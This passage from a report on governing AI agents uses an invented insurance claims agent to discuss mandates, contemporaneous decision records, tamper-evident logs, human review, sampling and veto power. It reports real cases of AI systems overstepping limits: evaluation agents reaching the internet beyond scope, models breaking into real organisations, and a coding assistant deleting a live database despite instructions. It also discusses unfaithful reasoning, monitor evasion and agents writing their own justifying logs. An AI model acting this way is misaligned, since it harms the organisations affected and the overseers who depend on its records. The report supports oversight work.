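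The record names four roles: a programme owner, a test environment owner, a security lead who can stop the test, and an incident lead who takes charge if something goes wrong. Before the test, the owners sign the record and independently test the boundary it describes. During the test, software outside the agent's control allows an action only if its type is permitted, its target is on the approved list, its estimated risk is below a threshold, and the authorisation is still valid. After an incident, testing resumes only when the team has shown that it fixed the cause.

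The record would have addressed a different weakness at each company. Anthropic and Irregular both believed their environment had no internet access, so they would probably have signed a statement saying so. The independent test would have exposed the error, so it matters more than the signatures. Google's model would have had to get past a list of approved targets. OpenAI's agents might have defeated some of the enforcement software too, but a written stopping condition could have ended the evaluation on 27 June, almost two weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

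These are judgements in hindsight, and Raftari presents the record as a proposal that still needs testing. He hypothesises that enforcing scope through software will produce fewer unauthorised actions than written instructions alone, and that agreed stopping thresholds will shorten the time between detecting a problem and containing it. He says frequent false alarms, or equally good results from simpler controls, would count against his framework.

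He also suggests testing whether a person can really stop an agent by comparing the shortest time in which the agent could do harm with the time it takes to raise an alarm and halt it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. At the invented insurer, two or three more decisions would go through before a halt at that speed. If the supervisor needed 20 minutes to notice the problem, about 83 would go through in that time.

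The same policy requires a review before OpenAI moves a model from research to use by its own staff, and again before public release. In effect, somebody has to approve each widening of the model's mandate. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had gone further and proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI describes this as an aspiration. Such reviews cover the model in general and can't establish whether £5,000 is a sensible limit for the invented insurer's customers, so the insurer still needs its own mandate.

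### Where a mandate runs out

Any mandate will include some vague goals. "Pay valid claims promptly" doesn't specify how much time the agent should spend on a claim that is probably valid. An institution can replace the phrase with a precise target, such as settling 95% of claims within a day, but the agent might then meet the target by approving doubtful claims as the deadline approaches. Checks on individual actions only partly solve this. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that his method can't detect whether the agent's declared intent matches what its principal wants, or whether a series of legitimate steps adds up to something harmful.

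An agent may also fail to notice that a consideration applies. Baum and colleagues cite evidence that language models reason well about neatly summarised ethical cases but struggle to pick out the morally relevant details in messy material. For example, a policyholder might mention on the third page of a letter that her father's oxygen machine has no power. The mandate gives urgent priority to families without water, heating or a secure front door, so an agent that reads it narrowly could leave her in the ordinary queue.

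Handover triggers are meant to cover cases the rest of the mandate does not, but somebody has to choose them in advance too. Suppose a river floods 600 homes in one town. Many of the claims share a builder, and neighbours send photographs of the same street, so the agent hands all 600 to employees, as the mandate requires. At ten minutes each, the claims would take 100 hours, a day's work for 12 or 13 people. If only two people were available, some families without heating would wait more than six working days for a decision that the mandate requires on the first.

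The head of claims could relax the trigger for that town, but this would also make it easier for a fraudster to get a false claim through. The mandate can specify beforehand who may make that decision and how long it applies, but not whether the decision is right, because nobody knows yet how many of the 600 claims are honest.

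## What counts as evidence made at the time

Suppose the head of claims does relax the handover trigger for the flooded town, and 30 of the 600 claims later turn out to be false. When the risk committee asks why, the head of claims might produce a four-line note written on the morning of the flood, or explain from memory. Fischhoff's students couldn't ignore an outcome they had read about, and a manager who has lived through one may not be able to either. The note may contain a bad argument, but knowledge of the 30 false claims can't have influenced it.

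Courts and laboratories preferred records of this kind long before anyone had an AI agent to supervise.

### Reasons supplied later

Between 1937 and 1940, the managers of an American utility company bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering how to reorganise it. The Commission approved a plan that gave other preferred shareholders new stock but gave the managers only their purchase price back, with 4% interest. It had found no fraud, and based this treatment entirely on rules it believed courts had already set for people in positions of trust.

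The courts had set no such rule, so the Commission argued instead that its long experience with reorganisations justified strictness. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court majority refused to uphold the order on that ground. A court must judge an agency's order by the reasons the record shows the agency acted on, even if the agency could have found better ones. The Court added that it did not require those reasons to be written in any particular style.

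American law holds agencies more strictly to the reasons they gave at the time than it holds courts or legislatures. An appeal court can uphold a correct judgment that rests on a wrong reason, and Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds Congress never stated. In the 1943 opinion, the difference depends on who had the power to decide. Congress had given this policy choice to the Commission, so a court could not make it. Similarly, if the mandate at the invented insurer gives the flood decision to the head of claims, a good argument that a lawyer thinks of in March doesn't show that the head of claims considered it in November.

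The rule doesn't always change the result. The Commission reconsidered the case, rewrote its reasoning and reached the same conclusion, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in 1947. An agency can sometimes repair a poor record by deciding again, but the insurer can't do that with money it has already paid.

English courts treat public bodies similarly, but with more exceptions. In *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov* (1995), an applicant who had moved from Greece asked for emergency housing. The council sent enquiries to Greece, received no reply, and refused. An officer later told the court that the real reason was that the applicant still had accommodation in Greece. The Court of Appeal would not let the council change its reasons.

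UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) explains that a court may still admit later evidence that clarifies the original reasons or, exceptionally, corrects or adds to them. It describes a planning committee that approved 25 houses under a policy allowing "no more than about 12" and gave reasons that overlooked the conflict. In court, the council offered evidence that everyone at the meeting had known the policy's terms. The Court of Appeal held the council to its official record, although the later evidence may well have been true. Under a more recent case reported by Estates Gazette, courts generally exclude evidence that contradicts the record made at the time, but can admit an explanation of what the record meant.

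These rules bind public bodies, not private insurers, but the risk committee could reasonably adopt the English version. It could let the head of claims explain what "for now" meant in the note, but it should be much more sceptical if they say the real reason was one the note doesn't mention.

### Records made in the ordinary course of work

In another branch of American law, the hearsay rules limit when a court can rely on a document whose author isn't there to answer questions. Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for business records. Somebody with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the events it describes. The business must have kept the record in the course of a regular activity, and must make such records as a regular practice. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source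 or preparation was untrustworthy.

The purpose of a record matters as well as its date. In *Palmer v. Hoffman*, decided the same day as *Chenery*, a railway wanted to use a statement that its engine driver, who had since died, had given two days after an accident. The Supreme Court excluded the statement because the railway's business was running trains, and a report of this kind was mainly useful in lawsuits. The invented insurer's staff use the payment log every day to balance the accounts, so they have a reason to notice errors. A memo that the head of claims writes for the lawyers, after an investigator has found the reused photograph, deserves less trust even if it is written just as soon after the events it describes.

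Drug regulators apply an even stricter standard to laboratories and factories, whose records must be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA). A technician who weighs a sample at 10:05 must enter the weight in the permanent record then. The US Food and Drug Administration does not accept writing it on scrap paper, copying it into a notebook later and throwing the scrap away. Nobody could then tell whether the technician had copied the number correctly or had chosen a better one after seeing the other results. Accuracy is a separate requirement because a weight written down at 10:05 can still be wrong.

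### What an outsider needs from a record

For Solozobov, a record must have three properties to count as governance evidence. It must be reconstructable, meaning an outsider can work out from it what happened and on what basis. It must be evaluable, meaning the outsider can also judge whether the decision process was adequate to the risk. It must also be contemporaneous, meaning a person or system made it when the decision took place.

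The "Fraud check passed" note beside each of the 40 bad claims was made at the time but fails the other two tests. An investigator's thorough report might pass those two but fail the third because it was written three weeks later. The easiest case to overlook is a system whose owner can replay any decision exactly, with the same inputs, software and result. The replay would show that the agent followed its rules when it paid for water damage that never happened, but not whether those rules made sense or whether anyone had information that should have changed them.

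*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) turns the three tests into a record format that software can fill in, with six groups of fields. Solozobov compared it with more than 25 existing formats and found none with the same coverage. Some recorded what a model had calculated, and others recorded which rules had applied or which computers had been running, so an investigator would have had to combine the records.

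### A payment with a score of 0.72

Solozobov's running example is a transaction that a fraud model scores at 0.72. A rule sends transactions scoring 0.75 or higher to a person for review, so this one passes, and it later turns out to be fraud. An investigator needs to know whether the score was right, whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for this kind of transaction, and whether something went missing between the model and the rule.

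If the transaction were the invented £3,000 payment for water damage, the six groups might contain the following:

| Group | What it records | For this payment |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What started the decision; each input with its source and version | A claim form, three photographs, the policy and a repair estimate |
| Logic | The model, its version and output; the rule, its version and the result | Score 0.72; review threshold 0.75; pay |
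| Boundary | Which other systems contributed, and what should happen if one fails | The estimation service supplied the repair cost; if it is unavailable, hold the claim |
| Quality | Confidence, missing or old data, and when somebody last checked the model's calibration | No inputs missing; model last checked in January |
| Human override | Whether a person changed the result and, if so, who, why and how quickly | None |
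| Time | Time, sequence number, a link to the previous record, and how long to keep this one | Friday, 14:06; record 700 of 2,000 |

The January date might be the most useful entry, because if the gang's way of altering photographs first appeared in April, nobody had tested the model against it. The boundary group is the most unusual, because Solozobov didn't find it as a separate requirement in any of the work he surveyed. However, Singh, Cobbe and Norval had already argued in *Decision Provenance* (2018) for recording how data moves between organisations, because people usually lose sight of it once it leaves their own.

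The logic group records that the threshold was 0.75 but may not record why. The rule's version number therefore has to lead to a document in which whoever set the threshold gave their reasons at the time. Without that document, the committee could reconstruct the payment perfectly but not evaluate it.

Three weeks later, the investigator will want to add that the claim was false. Under Solozobov's scheme, nobody may edit the original record, so the investigator adds a new one that refers to it. The committee can then see what the insurer knew on the Friday and, separately, what it learned afterwards.

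The scheme has three levels of detail because full records take more space and processing. A lightweight record takes about 200–500 bytes and contains little more than an identifier, the result, the time and whether a person intervened. A fuller one takes 2–5 kilobytes, and a complete one 5–20 kilobytes. Solozobov suggests keeping the fuller records for decisions that cross a risk threshold or trigger an alert.

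That would be a bad choice for this payment, which scored 0.72, crossed no threshold and triggered no alert. The insurer would keep only the lightweight record, which doesn't contain the score. The frauds a model misses are, almost by definition, the ones it rated as ordinary. An insurer short of space should also keep complete records for a random sample of ordinary payments, and for those just below the threshold. Solozobov does recommend at least the middle level for every decision by a high-risk system under the EU AI Act.

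### How much each kind of system can record

Solozobov also rated how many of the six groups different systems fill in the normal course of their work, without extra logging:

| System | Groups filled | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | The rules are readable and have versions; only the tamper-evident timing needs extra software |
| Rules combined with a learned model | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | Thresholds and referrals are explicit, but the model's inputs need extra logging |
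| Learned model with human review | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | The owner can rerun the stored model, but the other groups need extra work |
| Team of AI agents | 0 of 6 | 0.00 | The reasoning is inaccessible, and one decision has no clear edge |

These ratings come from one author, Solozobov, who analyzed types of system and did not measure anything. The numbers also depend on giving no credit when a system only partly fills a group. With half credit, they become 0.92, 0.75, 0.58 and 0.17, in the same order. The zero applies only to teams in which one agent divides up a task and delegates the parts to others, and simpler agents may do better.

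In the middle of the table, a model combined with fixed rules scores higher than a model whose decisions a person reviews, even though it is more automated, because rules leave a definite trace and a reviewer's judgement often doesn't. The invented insurer can therefore put explicit rules around its agent. Even if nobody can establish why the agent found a photograph convincing, the payment system can record which limit and threshold it applied.

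In a small test reported in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, Solozobov (2026) ran one made-up example through six common formats for recording what agents do, including those of Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. He checked whether seven facts could be recovered, among them the inputs, the action, the person in charge and the policy that allowed the action. The formats scored between 42.9% and 85.7%. All six preserved the action, but none preserved the model's reasoning, and three had no record of the policy.

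The test doesn't show how these products perform in a real company, because it used only one invented example per format and Solozobov alone classified the results. He also applied the test to public reports of a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to make such changes. The reports established what the assistant did and for whom, but not which policy or authorisation had allowed it.

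### Why an agent's own explanation is weak evidence

The claims agent could write a paragraph of reasons for every payment, but those reasons may not describe the computation that produced the decision, because the model generates them as it generates any other text. If the insurer filed them as the decision logic, the record could be wrong. An agency's written reasons in a *Chenery* case are its official reasons because officials adopted them as the basis for the order, but a language model's explanation doesn't have that standing.

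Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account of its reasoning with the computation that produced its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the standard school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

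That explanation came after the answer, but reasoning written at the time can also leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, slipped hints into multiple-choice questions for models that reason in writing before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

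Written reasoning is still worth keeping. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had much more trouble hiding their intentions from a monitor when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning. An investigator can treat that reasoning like a witness statement, as a source of leads to check against other evidence. A mention of a matching photograph in the agent's notes on the water damage claim would be important evidence that the agent registered the match, but the agent may have registered it without mentioning it.

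Experiments provide better evidence than explanations, as Anthropic found when it reran the research model that had stopped on its own during a cybersecurity test. The insurer could rerun the £3,000 claim 100 times unchanged and 100 times with a different photograph. If the agent paid equally often in both sets, the photograph probably didn't matter, whatever reasons the agent gave. This works only if the insurer kept the original inputs and can still use the same version of the model, so it has good reason to store those before any explanations.

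An agent may write its own log, and Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that it may also produce the explanation, the validation and the confidence statement that justify its action. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that they examined, 37 clearly showed monitoring records, but only 4 clearly showed a validator independent of the agent. These counts don't measure how often such controls exist, because developers may have controls that they don't describe in public.

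Solozobov argues, without testing the claim, that an agent's stated reasons count as governance evidence only if something more reliable supports them, such as a check by ordinary software. At the invented insurer, the payment system should write the entry for each payment, and the agent should be unable to edit it. The agent's reasons can go in a separate field, labeled as the agent's own. If the agent writes that it compared the photographs with the archive, the archive should have a matching request from 14:06.

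### Making later changes visible

Even if the agent can't access the log, the insurer's employees could still alter it. A common safeguard uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a 32-byte string. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string.

In a hash chain, the hash of each record also covers the hash of the record before it:

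*h*ₙ = SHA-256(record *n* together with *h*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose an employee changes the score in record 700 from 0.72 to 0.52, so that the fraud looks harder to spot. The hash of record 700 no longer matches the one stored in record 701. The employee could correct record 701, but that would change its hash too, so they would have to correct all 1,300 later records.

A computer can recalculate 1,300 hashes almost instantly, so the chain alone gives no protection against someone who controls the whole log. But if somebody outside the insurer holds a copy of the day's last hash, the employee can't change that copy, and the rewritten chain won't match it. An auditor could hold it, or the insurer could send it to a trusted timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both without seeing the claims. The signature proves that the records existed by that time, but not that the events in them happened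 at the times recorded in the log. A simpler way to make a hash hard to alter is to publish it, as the company Surety began doing in 1995 with a small weekly notice in the *New York Times*.

A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, makes it easier to check one record without seeing the rest. For the 2,000 records of the invented Friday, the software would:

1. Calculate the hash of each record.
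2. Put the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which leaves 1,000.
3. Repeat this until one hash, the root, is left. The numbers fall to 500, 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.
4. Give the root to somebody outside the insurer.

Suppose a family whose roof claim the agent refused wants proof that its record was in Friday's log. The insurer gives the family the record, its position, and the hash it is combined with at each step up to the root. The family combines these in order and checks that the result matches the root. Because 2,000 is between 2¹⁰ (1,024) and 2¹¹ (2,048), there are at most 11 steps and so at most 11 hashes, which take up 352 bytes with SHA-256. The proof reveals nothing readable about the other 1,999 claims.

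The family must get the root from someone other than the insurer. Otherwise a dishonest insurer could keep two logs and show different roots to different people. If the auditor, the regulator and the family compare roots, they can detect this.

Salfeld-Nebgen's certificate system stores its decisions in this kind of log. An outsider can check the signatures, reapply the fixed rule to the certified facts, and confirm that the control system reached the right result. This is a stronger test than checking for alterations, but it works only for the part of the decision that follows a fixed rule.

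### What an intact log cannot show

*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) separates whether a system can produce evidence from whether anyone should believe it. Hashes help with a small part of the second question, because they can show that a record hasn't changed since a certain time but not that it was true when the system wrote it. Solozobov gives the example of a transaction that would score 0.85 with correct data but scores 0.62 because a table is out of date. The record accurately preserves the inputs the model received, and an auditor who looked only at the log would find it complete.

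The most damaging British example is Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, in cases involving Horizon's figures. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in the software could make it show shortfalls that didn't exist, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions by statute in 2024.

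One fault shows why a hash chain would not have been enough. In 2015, a branch at Dalmellington in Scotland moved £8,000 in cash to a smaller outlet. The screen appeared to stick, somebody pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded four deliveries, or £32,000 in all. The branch seemed to be missing £24,000. All four entries were made at the time, and a chain would have preserved the three false ones along with the true one. The chain might have exposed a Fujitsu employee who altered an old entry, but not one who added a false transaction in the normal way.

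English law made such errors harder to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that section, courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. This presumption is convenient when nobody contests the record, as with most phone bills, but it meant the sub-postmasters had to find evidence of faults in a system they didn't run, while Fujitsu held the records of the system's known errors. The presumption still applied in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing it.

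A policyholder who disputed the claims agent's records would face the same difficulty. The insurer and its provider could reduce it by disclosing known faults, test results and software changes along with the log.

An intact log may also be incomplete. Gaps in the sequence numbers reveal deleted records, but not payments that were never logged. *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement* (2026) therefore scores the completeness of an audit chain separately from its cryptographic validity. To check completeness, the insurer needs a second source. If the bank sent 1,700 payments on the Friday and the log contains 1,660, 40 are missing. Refusals are harder to check because no money moves, so somebody would have to compare the log with the claims that arrived.

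The log also can't establish that a human review was real. Solozobov's record includes the time between the system's result and the person's intervention, which would have helped expose the 1.2-second reviews reported at Cigna. But reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a case open without reading it. Solozobov accepts that a trace can't distinguish a careful review from a ceremonial one. He also expects his format to drift from actual practice, as other official paperwork does. An auditor can test the reviewers more directly by inserting a few false claims and seeing how many they catch.

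### Privacy, storage and time

The invented insurer would need little storage. Complete records of 20 kilobytes for each of 2,000 daily decisions come to 40 megabytes a day, or about 15 gigabytes a year, not counting photographs. A single hash chain would also be fast enough. Solozobov's most pessimistic estimate is that one chain could handle three complete records a second, and the agent makes only about one decision every 14 seconds. He extrapolated his estimates from other people's tests and has not measured his own format. The estimates matter more for a payment network that handles thousands of transactions a second.

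The larger costs are connecting the agent, the estimation service and the payment system so that their records share an identifier, and paying people to read those records.

Complete records also contain a lot of personal information about customers. A home insurance claim may include photographs of a child's bedroom, a list of valuables and a letter about an illness. Data protection law in Britain and the EU requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, which conflicts with a policy of recording everything in case somebody asks.

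Solozobov proposes storing hashes in place of personal details. An investigator who obtains the original document can then confirm that the agent used it. But a hash hides a value only if there are too many possible values to try. A claim of up to £5,000 has only 500,000 possible values in pence, and a laptop could hash them all in about a second, so the insurer would need to add a secret random number to each value before hashing it. The committee still could not use a hash to find out what a document contained if the document no longer exists.

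Permanent records create a related problem when a customer has the right to have data erased. The insurer can encrypt the personal details, store them outside the log, and put only their hash in the log. Destroying the key then makes the details unreadable without breaking the log's hash chain. Destroying it also makes the decision impossible to evaluate, so the insurer should first check whether anyone is still disputing the claim.

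The EU AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. That would be long enough for the investigator who finds the reused photograph after three weeks, but might not be for the family with the damaged roof, since people in England usually have six years to sue for breach of contract. Keeping everything for six years would preserve the family's evidence, but a hacker could then steal six years of photographs from inside people's homes.

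Different people also need different parts of a record. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a full trace can expose sensitive data, while a summary can omit the evidence somebody needs to challenge a decision. They suggest separate views for different roles, all linked to the same record. The supervisor might see the day's totals, while the family might see its own claim and the reason for refusal. The auditor could open complete records for a sample of cases and for every disputed case.

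This would still leave some hard choices, such as how long the insurer should keep policyholders' letters. If the agent overlooked a mention of an oxygen machine on the third page of a letter, nobody can judge the mistake without reading the letter. But the insurer has to decide how long to keep the letter when nobody yet knows that the agent made a mistake.

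## Who checks, when, and with what power

The hypothetical insurer could keep the letter about the oxygen machine for six years without anyone reading it, so someone has to examine the records, monitor the agent while it runs, and have the power to act on what they find. The word "oversight" covers four different jobs here. An employee can approve or refuse one payment before the money leaves. A supervisor can watch the whole stream of payments and step in when something looks wrong. A reviewer can study a sample of finished cases. An outsider can judge whether the insurer should be running the agent this way.

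Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, argue that an overseer needs the power to intervene, access to the facts, the authority to act, and procedures for passing a problem on. Their list comes from a three-day workshop of 30 experts, not from an experiment, but it is a sensible start. Adding time, competence and independence gives different requirements for each job at the insurer:

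| Job | Information | Time | Competence | Independence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | The claim itself, not only the agent's summary | Minutes, before payment | Can assess a claim without the agent | No target for speed | Refuse the payment |
| Watching operations | Live totals, alarms, and whether the checks are working | Seconds or minutes | Knows what a normal day looks like | No penalty for a false alarm | Stop or restrict all payments |
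| Reviewing samples | Complete records and original documents | Days | Experience of fraud and wrongful refusals | Did not write the agent's terms | Reopen cases, require new terms |
| Judging the institution | The mandate, test results, complaints, and anything the insurer would prefer to withhold | Weeks | Can challenge the insurer's own experts | The insurer does not choose, pay or dismiss them | Publish, order changes, suspend the agent |

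### Approving each payment

At three minutes per claim, approving all 2,000 daily claims would take 100 hours, or a full day's work for 12 or 13 people. Settling the claims without the agent would take 42 people, so an insurer might consider paying for the reviews, but they would be worth the money only if the reviewers noticed the agent's mistakes.

In 2022, Ben Green, who studies government technology at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight the policies expect. He also thought the policies made things worse, because the promise of a human reviewer made it easier to justify using a faulty algorithm. He proposed that agencies should first have to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and then submit it to public review. His advice has had limited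 influence in the United States. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes keeping a human in the loop as the safeguard that is quickly becoming the default for government AI.

Green wrote before AI agents were common, but newer experiments support his doubts about reviewers. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on diagnosis, against 85% for the others, although all 44 had been trained to use AI.

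Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave reported similar results in 2026 from three experiments with 1,372 people, who answered reasoning questions and could consult an AI assistant. In the first experiment, compared with people working alone, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not remove the pattern.

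The design of the task also affects how many errors reviewers catch. In another 2025 experiment, Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's suggested annotations. People who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to flag errors. An insurer could easily create the same incentive by letting reviewers approve a payment with one click but requiring a form to refuse it. Tired reviewers would then approve more payments.

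None of these participants was supervising an agent. Anthropic's usage figures are more direct evidence. The company reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. A month earlier, it had found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions to watching the agent work, which isn't obviously careless.

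A high approval rate is also hard to interpret. On the invented Friday, a perfect reviewer would have approved 98% of the payments and a reviewer who never looked would have approved 100%. An insurer that didn't already know the fraud rate couldn't tell from the approval rate which reviewer it had, but the false claims that an auditor inserts would show the difference.

Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests for approval lead to fatigue and superficial consent. They would require approval only for actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, or that affect people other than the user, and they insist that it come before the action. Only 6 of the 63 public papers and documents they examined clearly showed where such checkpoints were. The hypothetical insurer might send its 60 largest claims each day to an employee, who could spend ten minutes on each, or ten hours in all. The employee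 could properly check those 60 but would miss most of the frauds, which averaged only £3,000.

### Watching the agent run

The shift supervisor has only 14 seconds per claim, too little time to read it, and has to rely on totals and alarms. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that people shouldn't have to monitor an AI system constantly, and that if they must keep correcting it, the organisation should replace or reconfigure it. He proposes that people pay attention at specific times or on specific occasions, and be able to intervene without shutting everything down.

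Herrmann's simplest example is a driver who pauses an automatic parking system while small children walk past. A driver could also take over the steering for a while, or change a setting for one manoeuvre. Each intervention ends by itself, so nobody has to remember to switch the system back. The invented supervisor could likewise hold all water damage claims for two hours, or lower the limit to £1,000 until Monday. Someone nervous about stopping payments to 2,000 households may be willing to do either. His chapter is conceptual and doesn't test whether people intervene sooner when they have these options.

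A supervisor also depends on whoever built the software that flags problems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document of that name, says that software at Anthropic flags suspicious runs by its models and that about 50 a week reach a person. A person can read 50 runs carefully, but won't see what the software misses. The commentary also notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had previously failed to notice, in one of its filters for chemical and biological risks.

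### Reviewing a sample

If 2% of the agent's decisions are wrong, as on the invented Friday, each randomly chosen claim has a 98% chance of being sound. The chance that all of *n* claims are sound is therefore about 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one error, the insurer needs

1 − 0.98ⁿ ≥ 0.95,

which is true once *n* reaches 149. At three minutes each, 149 claims take about seven and a half hours, so one person can review them in a day.

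This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If they spot only half, the detectable error rate is 1%, and the sample has to grow to 299. The experiments on automation bias suggest that reviewers should form their own view of a claim before they see the agent's decision.

The sample would include about three of the 40 frauds on average, and the agent would already have paid them. The sample is mainly useful for estimating how often the agent makes errors. If a reviewer who misses nothing finds no errors in 149 claims, the insurer can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 2%.

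That is not very reassuring if some errors are much worse than others. Suppose one decision in 10,000, or about one every five days, leaves a household in the ordinary queue when it has an oxygen machine and no power. Each day's sample would have about a 1.5% chance of including such a case, and on average 12 of these households would go unnoticed before the reviewer found one. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the insurer would have to review 29,956 claims, which is 15 days of the agent's entire output.

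The worst errors can be very rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases like those in which the company's models had broken into real organisations. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew of and no others as serious. If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample would have needed about 254 million transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one.

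Anthropic instead searched for signs of trouble. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts that contained traces of internet access, such as public web addresses, and the company's own model, Claude, then reviewed them. This is much more efficient than random sampling, but it finds only the kinds of problem somebody thought to look for, and a model might overlook faults it shares with the model under review. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth incident because it left out the relevant set. Anthropic noticed the omission while gathering transcripts to show METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

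The insurer could combine the two methods by searching every letter for words such as "oxygen" and "dialysis" and also reviewing a random sample for problems it hasn't anticipated.

### Letting the affected person object

When the agent refuses a family's honest claim for a damaged roof, the family knows the damage is real, but no reviewer can see that in the record. The family's objection is therefore a check on the agent as well as a way for the family to get its money.

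To object, the family needs to know that the insurer refused the claim, why it did so, who is responsible, and where to complain. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a company can have a perfect technical record while the person affected has no notice, no reference number, and no way to get a correction. Of the 63 papers and documents they examined, only one clearly showed a way to challenge an agent's action, and only two clearly showed how to recover from a bad one.

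The person who hears the objection must have the authority to pay the claim and should look at the evidence afresh. If the agent that refused the claim also handles the objection, the family gets no independent review. Suppose the insurer refuses 100 claims a day, one family in ten objects, and each objection takes half an hour to review. The reviews would take five hours of staff time a day, which the insurer can afford. If the insurer rejects the objection, a British family can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the insurer if the family accepts it.

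Objections can't replace the other checks, because the 40 fraudsters will never object, and neither will many honest people who are ill, busy or unsure of their rights. So if the family wins because the agent misread a policy term, the insurer should look for other refusals in which the agent quoted the same term, whether or not anyone complained.

### Someone who can refuse

All of these checks may produce records without changing anything. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) centres its argument on this problem. It focuses mainly on companies developing the most advanced AI, but calls for hospitals, banks and insurers to apply the same test.

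They distinguish control from the ability to warn, audit or recommend. In their definition, control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and prevent or interrupt the action in time to change the outcome. They argue that a record naming the decision-maker provides answerability, because that person can be asked to explain the decision. It provides accountability only if the explanation can lead to a consequence, such as a correction, compensation, a change in the institution or a penalty.

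They therefore ask who inside an organisation can reject a decision, who outside it checks that decision, and what happens when AI development moves faster than anyone can check. An answer must include a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a power to stop, which someone has used or tested. They would accept an honest statement that nobody has tested that power. They find the number of decisions changed after a challenge most informative, because a count of emergency stops might reflect either vigilance or poor earlier control.

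To answer the third question, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing how long each new system takes to build and how long an independent team takes to complete a review defined in advance. If the provider of the invented claims agent released a new version every six weeks and each review took eight, the reviewers would fall two weeks further behind with every version. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this kind of backlog "review debt". They want a rule, set in advance, about what reviewers must finish before the next step, though they don't claim that checking should always be faster than building.

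The argument about consequences is sound and consistent with Bovens's definition of accountability. But accountability doesn't always require the power to refuse an action. An ombudsman, for example, can hold an insurer accountable without being able to stop payments. A veto is necessary when the harm would be irreversible, because consequences would then come too late to help the victim. Veto power also has drawbacks that the paper barely discusses. Someone who is blamed for failing to stop the agent but not for false alarms will tend to stop it too often, and families without heating will wait longer.

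For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues also ask for less than their argument calls for. They ask companies only to publish their decision records, their two time measurements and the names of those who hold each power, because one company can do this alone. A binding power to stop would come later, through a contract and eventually a law. By the paper's own reasoning, publication without such a power provides only answerability. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this and call their proposal a start. They compared it with 50 older mechanisms, from football referees to stock exchange trading halts, but accept that neither this comparison nor the theory they cite establishes that their measures will work.

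### What METR could see at Anthropic

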